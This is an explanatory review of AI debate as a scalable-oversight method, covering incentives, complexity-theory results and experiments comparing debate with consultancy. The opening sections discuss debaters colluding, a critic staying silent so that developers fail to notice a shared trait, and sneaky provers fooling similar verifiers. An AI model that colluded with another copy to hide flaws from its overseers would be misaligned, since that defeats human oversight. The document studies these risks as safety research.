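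Unlike petrol station owners, who remember last week's prices, DeepMind's debaters start each game afresh. The training procedure also discourages Bob from staying silent about flaws in Alice's solutions. To train Bob, Kenton and colleagues keep one of Alice's solutions fixed and draw several independent critiques of it, each with its own reward. If one critique exposes a flaw and convinces the judge, it earns a higher reward than critiques that don't mention the flaw, and training makes it more probable. A truce between Alice and Bob can therefore last only if the policy almost never produces such a critique.

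*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both players at equilibrium, and players with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium during training. This argument has a gap, because a model that deliberately avoided certain critiques could prevent training from ever rewarding them. Developers would then need evidence that further exploration would not uncover a much better strategy, and nobody yet has a reliable way to get it.

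The two roles' rewards can remain opposed when one model plays both, because training credits each role's text with that role's own reward. If training credited all the text with the sum of the two rewards, the total would be 1 in every game and the model would learn nothing from the verdicts. A model that came to care about its combined reward would also be indifferent to who won, and other goals could then decide how it played.

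Shared goals are the hardest case, because the zero-sum condition governs only the rewards that developers hand out. Two lawyers in a lawsuit want opposite verdicts, but if both charge by the hour, both gain from a longer trial. Suppose that each player values some further outcome $G$ as well as its reward:

$$U_A = R_A + G, \qquad U_B = R_B + G, \qquad U_A + U_B = 1 + 2G$$

The total is no longer constant. For example, $G$ might be the chance that developers fail to notice a trait both copies would prefer to keep. Bob keeps silent if exposing Alice's flaw would raise his reward by 0.3 but lower $G$ by 0.5.

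Even players with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they hold different beliefs. Two gamblers with opposite bets on a match both want it to go ahead, because each expects to win. Two debaters might likewise both steer a judge towards a strange and risky argument if each expects to win it. Copies of one model should have such conflicting expectations less often than unrelated models, which is one advantage of self-play.

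Some proposals try to limit what players can gain outside the game. *The “AI Debate” Debate* describes putting the human moderator in a sealed box and ending the debate when the moderator leaves. The debaters then can't improve their result by persuading the moderator to run dangerous code, because the result is settled before the moderator can run it. This works for debaters that care only about the current debate, but not for those that care about what the code does afterwards. Adding an opponent does not solve that problem, which also arises with a single model.

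The DeepMind runs give a little evidence against the simplest kind of collusion, because Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. However, those models probably had no long-term plans to protect, so the runs are little evidence about more capable models that might have them.

### Blind spots that nobody chooses

Bob can also stay silent because he has not seen the flaw. If a model has learned a false rule about probability, it may use the rule when playing Alice and approve of it when playing Bob. Bob would be rewarded for exposing the mistake, but he cannot find it. This looks like collusion in a transcript, but it requires no agreement, shared goal or wish to deceive.

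Suppose Alice gets 20 of 100 problems wrong and Bob normally misses 30% of her mistakes. If his misses are independent of hers, six errors get past him. But if half of her errors come from misconceptions he shares, he misses all ten of those and three of the rest, so 13 get past him. A larger reward for finding mistakes would discourage collusion, but it would not help Bob catch the ten errors that come from shared misconceptions until he learned something new.

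Choosing a critic from another company may be a weaker remedy than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and still finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

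Similarity between the models can also help an attacker. In the prover-verifier experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A much smaller verifier, with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, also failed, perhaps because it could not check the solutions at all.

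To tell a blind spot from collusion, a developer could prompt the model about the suspect step outside the debate. If it identifies the flaw there but not in the debate, it may be withholding it. But Saunders and colleagues found signs that models can recognise a bad answer without being able to identify what is wrong with it, or at least without reporting it. The critics in that study had no opponent to collude with, so a gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it reports does not prove collusion.

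### The cost of a critic that always attacks

Opposed rewards have a drawback even when they work as intended, because Bob is also rewarded when a correct answer loses. If Alice is right three times out of four, Bob spends three quarters of his practice attacking correct answers.

Suppose that the judge accepts any answer 95% of the time when Bob endorses it. When Bob attacks, the judge rejects a flawed answer 70% of the time and a sound one 30% of the time. Bob's expected reward then depends on the rule as follows, with his better choice in bold:

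| Bob earns reward for | Flawed answer: endorse | Flawed answer: attack | Sound answer: endorse | Sound answer: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's loss | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | **0.30** |
| Matching the judge's verdict | **0.95** | 0.70 | **0.95** | 0.30 |
| Matching the truth | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |

Under the debate rule, Bob attacks everything, and instructions do little to change this. Kenton and colleagues told Bob in some runs to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and in others to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he attacked and nitpicked in the same way under both prompts.

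Some researchers would rather reward critics for accuracy, because an attack from a critic that always attacks carries no information in itself. The judge has to evaluate the attack's content, and a weak judge may not be able to. If a critic endorses good answers and objects to bad ones, its position gives the judge a useful signal even before the judge reads the argument. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) develops this idea into a cooperative debate that rewards both players for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. In its mathematical model, competing debaters leave the judge no better informed than before the debate, while cooperating debaters help whenever they have relevant evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise proves that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation.

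Some experiments also support this. When Elasky and colleagues let critics choose a side, the critics' errors were mostly endorsing wrong answers, not inventing objections. Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the true answers, to say whether Alice's solutions were correct. Bob learned to do this reasonably well, so the policy can recognise sound work, but the debate reward does not encourage Bob to use that ability.

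The strongest reply is that someone has to know what is accurate. Developers turn to debate for tasks with no answer key, and without one they can only reward Bob for agreeing with the judge. In the table, Bob then endorses every answer, including the flawed ones, because endorsing is more likely to match the judge's decision. Alice and Bob are both rewarded when the judge accepts a mistake, so the judge has to find errors alone while Bob also vouches for the answer. It is troubling for the same reason that free critics tend to endorse wrong answers, since they miss the errors they were meant to catch.

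When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly even though he knew the truth, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. The case for cooperation also assumes that a competitor's messages are uninformative, which is reasonable if the judge can't check them. But if Bob points to a particular line of algebra and the judge can redo it, the judge learns something regardless of Bob's motive.

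A compromise is to make attacks risky. Suppose Bob gains a point if his attack succeeds and loses one if it fails. If he endorses the answer instead, he gets nothing when the judge accepts it, and both players lose a point when the judge rejects it. With the same judge, Bob's expected score from attacking is 0.40 on a flawed answer and −0.40 on a sound one, and his expected score from endorsing is −0.05 on either, so he now attacks flawed answers and endorses sound ones. This depends on the judge usually being right after Bob attacks. If attacks on sound answers succeeded 60% of the time, he would again attack everything. After an endorsement, both players still want the judge to accept the answer.

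RLAC shows that a critic can be both hostile and accurate, because a false objection earns it nothing. This requires a trustworthy check of each objection. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's findings with random ones, the share of correct facts in the smaller model's biographies started at 62% and ended at 61%. Checking one objection is often much easier than checking a whole answer, so this design can work for some tasks that have no answer key. But the check still requires a reference such as Wikipedia, and no reference work lists the hidden assumptions in a new research plan.

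## Errors found by an opponent: the argument and its premises

Single-model supervision trains a model to give the answer that the judge rates highest after reading it. Debate trains a model to give the answer that the judge still rates highly after hearing the most damaging objection anyone can raise. The argument for debate is that these answers often differ, and that the second is more likely to be right.

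### The answer that holds up best

Let $J(x,a)$ be the score that the judge gives to answer $a$ to question $x$. Leaving aside the drift penalty, single-model supervision favours

$$\arg\max_a\, J(x,a)$$

Let $J(x,a,c)$ be the score that the judge gives after also reading a critique $c$. Debate favours

$$\arg\max_a\, \min_c\, J(x,a,c)$$

Bob picks the critique that lowers the score most, and Alice picks the answer that scores highest after that critique. RLAC's objective has the same form, but its validator checks the critique, whereas a judge in debate has to weigh it.

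Suppose a shop asks why its online sales fell in March. One answer includes attractive charts but wrongly blames a competitor's discount. Another is clumsily written but correctly blames a faulty payment page.

| | Judge's score alone | Score after the best critique |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount (wrong, polished)** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Payment page (right, clumsy)** | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Without a critic, the judge prefers the wrong answer, the competitor's discount. Debate favours the right answer, the payment page, because the best objection to it is weaker. The best objection to the discount explanation is that the discount only began in April, which the judge can confirm from the competitor's advertisement. The best objection to the payment page explanation is that it doesn't rule out bad weather, which is fair but minor.

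The order reverses because the critique lowers the wrong answer's score by 0.5 and the right answer's by only 0.1. The wrong answer began 0.1 ahead, so any difference between the two reductions above 0.1 would have reversed the order. The debate does not make the judge more capable, and 0.6 is still a poor score for a correct answer.

The same arithmetic can also favor a wrong answer. If Bob found a false but convincing objection that lowered the payment-page answer to 0.2, the discount would win again. On a question the judge alone would have answered correctly, such an objection could make the verdict wrong.

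### What perfect debaters could prove to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to estimate how much an opponent could add. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly.

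If the program answers question $q$ by itself, it can solve only problems in the class P, which have fast solutions. Now let one model propose an answer $x$ for the program to check. The judge can then establish any statement of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)$$

which means that there is some $x$ that the program accepts. These problems form the class NP. For example, a school timetable without clashes can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a finished one. Irving and colleagues compare this level to ordinary reinforcement learning with one agent. The model can be far more capable than the judge, but the judge has to be able to check its finished answer unaided.

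With one reply from an opponent, the statement becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Alice wins if she can give an $x$ that the program accepts whatever $y$ Bob replies with. This is the max-min objective for a judge who can only accept or reject. In the holiday debate, one reply is enough if the traveller can compare any two destinations, because Bob will name a better place than Alaska if there is one.

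Longer debates add more alternations of $\exists$ and $\forall$. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. This class consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long, and it contains all of NP. The proof uses a textbook theorem for rewriting any such problem as an alternating formula. Alice makes the $\exists$ choices, Bob makes the $\forall$ choices, and $H$ checks the result.

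Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then divides it again, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
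|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

After six divisions, Alice has to claim that 57 is prime. The judge checks that her counts add up and notices that 57 is $3 \times 19$. If she had given the true total, she could have divided every range truthfully, and Bob would have had no winning choice.

The full tree of claims has 64 numbers at its tips, and the debate reaches only one of them. This path is good evidence about the whole tree because Bob chose it to expose a lie. A range of $2^{100}$ numbers would have to be halved 100 times, but would still need only one primality test. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading about $\log n$ bits of the debate transcript, where $n$ is the length of the question in bits.

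The comparison between NP and PSPACE overstates debate's advantage in one respect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, by an older theorem, a weak judge can verify any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted model at length. However, that theorem does not hold when the checking relies on a black box that people can consult but cannot write down as a formula, such as human opinion. Competing models can still help the judge in those cases, so in theory the opponent matters most for questions that depend on human judgement.

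### An experiment with six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried a simple debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few non-black pixels of each digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. After announcing their digits, they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The honest player won an image only if it beat all nine possible false digits. It won on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four.

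When the liar did not have to announce a digit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The result shows that honesty can have an advantage before a judge with very little information, but it provides no evidence about training, because the players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, and the researchers told one of them to be honest. A player also couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can invent an objection. Finally, the baseline used random pixels, so some of the gain may come from well-chosen evidence rather than opposition. A single player choosing pixels to support its own digit would have been a closer match to single-model supervision.

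### Five premises, beginning with the judge

When people or language models judge real debates, the argument that training will favour true answers needs five premises:

1. Every wrong answer has a flaw that the judge would recognise if someone pointed it out.
2. The opponent can find that flaw.
3. The opponent gains by pointing it out.
4. True objections move the judge more than false ones do.
5. Training brings the players close to equilibrium.

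Some wrong answers have no wrong step for an opponent to point to. Suppose a model simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and reports 100 heads. Each result is plausible by itself. The opponent can object to the total, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every misleading simulation has a feature like this that reveals the error.

Other flaws may involve ideas the judge doesn't understand. If a dispute narrows to whether a conclusion follows from three agreed statements, a judge can check the logic without understanding all the terms. But much expert reasoning is informal, and nobody knows how to reduce it to steps that can be checked this way.

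The rules of a debate can also prevent a player from showing the judge a flaw. Successful lies in the MNIST experiment were often claims that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not show the judge a black gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Researchers can check this premise without training a critic. They can collect answers they know are wrong, give experts plenty of time to write the best possible critiques, and see whether the judge changes its verdict. If it doesn't, a better Bob will not help. They should try judges of different strengths, because debate may need a judge above some minimum level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell for this idea.

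### The cost of finding a flaw

In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice miscounted. Finding out might take an impossible amount of counting, because the range contains $2^{100}$ numbers. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both players have unlimited computing power. With real computers, a liar might need little computation to make a false claim that an honest opponent lacks the computing power to refute.

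Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to limit the honest player's work. For a calculation of $T$ steps, the honest player needs only about $T \log T$ steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one player writes out every step, the other names one that they think is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs only a fixed number of human opinions, however long the calculation is.

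Human opinions vary, so another version of the protocol works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study for bad methods and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

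Small errors in such predictions can add up. Suppose changing every probability by at most $\epsilon$ changes the final result by at most $K\epsilon$. The number of opinions the judge needs then grows with $K^2$, so the method saves effort only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. For a calculation with a million steps, $K$ would have to be well below 1,000.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires a written argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. For a count of all the primes below $2^{100}$, that argument would be too long to manage. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to debate a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones without writing out the whole argument. They also want to prevent obfuscated arguments, in which neither player can feasibly find the flaw.

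In the newest of these protocols, from Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob can challenge one of them or object that her argument depends too much on small errors. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really do, so she has misreported at least one sixth of them. Bob picks one of her supposedly supporting papers at random and finds a false one with probability of at least

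$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false report could give her the majority, and Bob has only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Under the protocol, he can win by pointing out this fragility.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number $\rho$, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If Alice divides her claims $d$ times in succession, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so a few hundred repetitions would almost certainly expose her. Searching the whole tree, with 99 papers at each level, would require checking 970,299 claims.

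They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The drawback is that Alice cannot defend a true claim that rests on 50 papers out of 99. A chain of reasoning in which every step is essential is just as fragile, because an error in any step invalidates the conclusion.

Developers can test a particular critic's ability to find flaws more easily than they can test most of the premises. They can plant errors in long arguments, as OpenAI did with code for CriticGPT, and record how often Bob finds them as the arguments become longer or more fragile.

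### Paying the opponent to look

Zero-sum rewards give Bob an incentive to expose flaws, although he may care more about something outside the game. Developers can at least check that the incentive exists. They can choose flaws that Bob can identify when asked, then compare his average reward for raising them with his reward for staying silent.

Economists have long studied why it might help to hear from people with opposed interests. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) considers parties whose information the decision-maker can verify. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition, because silence is suspicious, as when a seller doesn't mention a car's mileage. An unsophisticated one learns only what someone chooses to reveal, and then sufficiently opposed interests can help. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition for full disclosure,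 which is that someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) gives another reason to hire opponents, which Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003). If an investigator's pay depends only on the final decision, finding one argument for a proposal and one against it can leave the decision unchanged, as if the investigator had found nothing. Two people who each look for one side's arguments are easier to motivate.

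Competing advisers can be useful even when all of them are biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each slightly biased toward its sponsor's drugs. If the biases cancel out on average, the doctor can do about as well as with an unbiased adviser, given some further assumptions. But a bias that all the advisers share doesn't cancel out, which is a concern when Alice and Bob are the same model.

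### True objections and false ones

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the decision-maker could verify the information provided, but Bob can make up an objection. Irving and colleagues therefore base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in every setting. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues also found that, without a word limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing at length.

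A wrong answer can win a debate even if both players say only true things. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models the world as a long list of features, of which each player can reveal $N$, always truthfully. The judge then makes the best estimate it can, without considering that the players chose what to reveal. If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, an honest player can reveal them all and win. If it depends on even one more, the error in the worst case is as large as possible.

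Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are tight. All ten are tight, but the judge initially gives each bolt an even chance of being tight. Each player can reveal four facts. The honest player shows four tight bolts, and the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts about the paint. Six bolts remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%.

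Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair, because one side needs more evidence than the other. They describe two other ways the honest player can lose. If the question is whether the number of tight bolts is even, each new bolt checked can reverse the answer, so the debate stays unsettled until the end. A player can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest player has to use a turn to show the solution, and may run out of turns.

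These failures occur partly because the players in the model can say so little. If Alice could claim that all ten bolts are tight and challenge Bob to name a loose one, a single exchange would settle the question. To decide whether the number of tight bolts is even, the players could divide the bolts into halves, as they did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey themselves expected that broad claims an opponent can later challenge would be critical for debate. A format in which players only present evidence lacks much of what makes the 2018 theorem work.

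They also propose treating a large advantage for whoever speaks last as a warning sign. If reversing the order of two optimal players moves the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, the debate can end at least 0.2 away from the truth. A small advantage is less informative. In the bridge debate, the judge reaches 1.6% whoever speaks first.

A more direct test is to have equally capable players defend right and wrong answers, let both practise against the judge, and compare how often they win. Practice matters because a judge may resist clumsy lies but still fall for carefully chosen ones.

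### Getting close enough to equilibrium

The theorems describe perfect play, and real training stops short of it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues took hope from Go programs that had become superhuman by playing against themselves. Later work makes that hope look weaker, because the superhuman program KataGo excelled against opponents like itself but remained very weak against an unusual one. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a strategy that beats KataGo in 97% of games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacking programs lose to most amateur players.

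Alice could likewise learn to write answers that survive Bob's usual critiques but would fail against one he never tries. Irving and colleagues also worried about cycles. Both players might become honest and, no longer seeing lies, forget how to expose them. Either player could then win by lying again.

The number of possible speeches makes equilibrium harder to reach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied repeated games with $N$ possible moves, where $N$ might be the number of all texts of a certain length. Even a device that always finds the best reply to an opponent's past moves is not enough for efficient learning in general. If the device can also add random noise before choosing, a player's average shortfall after $T$ rounds, compared with the best fixed move in hindsight, shrinks in proportion to

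$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}$$

The logarithm grows so slowly that $\ln N$ is only about 693 for $N = 2^{1000}$ possible texts. However, ordinary training finds good replies but does not reliably find the best ones, so this guarantee does not carry over directly to language models.

A better protocol may make the training target easier to reach. Li and colleagues designed one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning an honest player does well whatever the other player does. It improves on a protocol in which Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on how Alice lied. Li and colleagues expect the simpler target to make training more stable.

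Developers can freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her to look for the kind of weakness that KataGo had. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests this as a check on whether Alice has avoided exploring better strategies. If her reward falls sharply, the players were not near equilibrium, but she may still be vulnerable to an attack that this Bob didn't find even if her reward holds steady.

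## When a critic improves a weaker judge's verdict

A debate that falls short of equilibrium can still be useful if Bob's critique makes the judge right more often. Researchers can measure this without any training by having fixed models argue about questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right with and without an opponent. The results hold only for models that have not yet learned to exploit that judge.

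### Choosing a fair comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody replies. Comparing debate with a bare answer would mix two changes, because debate adds both an opponent and more argument for the judge to read. Consultancy also gives the judge the extra argument, so comparing it with debate tests the effect of the opponent.

The result depends heavily on who chooses the consultant's answer. In the original version of consultancy, researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Suppose a model solves 74% of problems by itself and a judge believes whatever it reads. The judge is right 74% of the time if the consultant argues for its own answers, but only 50% of the time if researchers assign them. In a debate between a right and a wrong answer, someone always defends the right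 one. Debate can therefore beat this kind of consultancy partly because researchers made the consultant defend wrong answers half the time.

In 2024 the researcher Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, which lets the model choose what to argue for. This is the fairer comparison for models that usually try to answer correctly. Consultancy with an assigned answer is still useful because it gives some idea of how a judge would cope with a model that often argued for things it knew to be false. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes this assigned version as a worst case of RLHF.

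### When only the debaters can read the story

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In two of them, published in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people short written arguments for two possible answers, one of them wrong. The arguments did not make people more accurate, even when a second turn let each side respond to the other.

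Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters were also people, but the debates were longer and more interactive, and the judges could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again hiding the story from the judge. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no arguments to read. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate. The comparison with consultancy is less impressive because, as Arnesen and colleagues point out, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, although half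 of the consultants were defending wrong answers.

Arnesen and colleagues retrained a GPT-4 Turbo judge to be less agreeable, then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates against itself. The debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters' reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on the true answers. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant mostly repeated quotations it had already used.

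They also tested two arrangements between consultancy and debate, which help to explain where the advantage comes from:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned a side | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can read and answer the other | 77% |

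In these experiments, the judge benefited mainly from hearing the case for each side, and very little from refutation. Averaging two separate consultancies cancels the judge's general tendency to agree, much as comparing two answers cancels a judge's tendency to score generously. Reading both sides together lets the judge weigh one quotation against another. These two changes account for seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate, leaving two for the debaters' ability to answer each other. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as those from debates with two turns.

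Hiding the story from the judge makes this result easier to get, because a debater can settle the question by quoting a sentence the judge could not otherwise see. But a judge that supervises a more capable model often has a different problem, such as being able to read a whole program but not find the bug. The advantage that Khan and colleagues found weakened when the judge could read the story too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to maths, code, logic and images. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than on the hidden stories, and when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

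### Eight comparisons with nothing hidden

The most detailed evidence on this harder case comes from the experiments with a critic that may agree. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported early results in which debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

Part of the trouble was that some of the tests used to check the programs were faulty. Elasky and colleagues later audited BigCodeBench, one of the collections of programming tasks they had used, and found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of values over a range of days, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the debaters' programs returned ten values, but the test required nine. A judge that reasonably accepted these programs was marked wrong. A critic could also win by correctly predicting that a good program would fail a faulty test.

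For their main experiment in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose tasks with more dependable answers. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve working out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They also added competition maths. In each pairing, a stronger model played both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The judge could read the full problem and proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct.

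They measured success by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that agrees with everything. The measure starts with two questions about the verdict "correct". Precision $P$ is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. They combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A second $F_1$ does the same for the verdict "incorrect", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60.8% of the answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer. Its accuracy is 60.8%. Its $F_1$ is 0.756 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", since it never catches a mistake, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

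The table gives the judges' macro-F1, multiplied by 100, in four formats. In consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer. With one critique, the judge reads the answer and the critic's opening statement. A full debate adds two rounds of speeches from both sides.

| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
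| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

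In three of the original five pairings for code and logic, full debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points. In the other two, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. With maths included, Elasky and colleagues count a benefit in five of the eight rows.

The maths results look weaker next to the first column, however. Consultancy made all three maths judges less accurate than they had been with the answer alone, so debate had a low score to beat. The gpt-oss judge, for example, fell from 75.0 to 68.2 when it read the proposer's defence, and debate only brought it back to 74.6. An ordinary AI judge in RLAIF reads just the answer. Compared with that, full debate raised scores by 15 points or more in three rows and by about five in another. Three rows changed by a point or less, and the smaller Qwen judge did five points worse on maths.

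The speeches after the first critique rarely changed the verdict. In the three code and logic pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the critique and verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, while the full debate cost about 6 cents. A developer who only wants a more accurate label can therefore stop after one critique. The players were untrained, though, and a rebuttal may matter more once Bob has learned to make false objections sound convincing.

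A commenter on the June update objected that macro-F1 might automatically favour debate, because it penalises judges that accept nearly every answer, and judges accept more answers after a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating how random verdicts would score at each judge's acceptance rate. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, acceptance rates explained only about one point of the 14-point gain in macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful code and logic pairings.

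The gain also wasn't simply due to more computing. On code, the judge for the larger Qwen model did not score significantly differently when it had two independent consultants instead of one, and the smaller Qwen judge scored 5.6 points lower.

### A better checker, and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust.

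The first condition is stricter than it sounds, because a model that solves more problems is not always better at checking solutions. The larger gpt-oss model solved 68% of the programming problems and its judge solved 59%, but the larger model was no better than the judge at assessing finished programs. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was less than one point better than its judge. The critic had a clear lead in the three pairings that improved.

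Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the larger Qwen pairing's code transcripts to a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that had written them. The stronger judge scored 80.5 after consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the original judge. Its score after debate was almost the same as the original judge's, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to about 3. The critic had less to add because the stronger judge could find more of the mistakes on its own.

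Simpler instructions for the original judge also halved the lead, to 7.3 points. The first instructions had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test of the program, which seems to have led the smaller judge to invent bugs when it had no critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing.

One of the programming problems illustrates the second condition. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself, and these sizes had to add up to a given total $s$. The proposer's program rejected any total below $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. When the judge read the answer alone, it reran the examples from the problem statement, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum.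 The judge then tested a case that neither debater had tried, with $n = 3$ and $s = 3$. The flattest tree with three nodes has a total of $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$, so the judge rejected the program for treating an impossible tree as possible.

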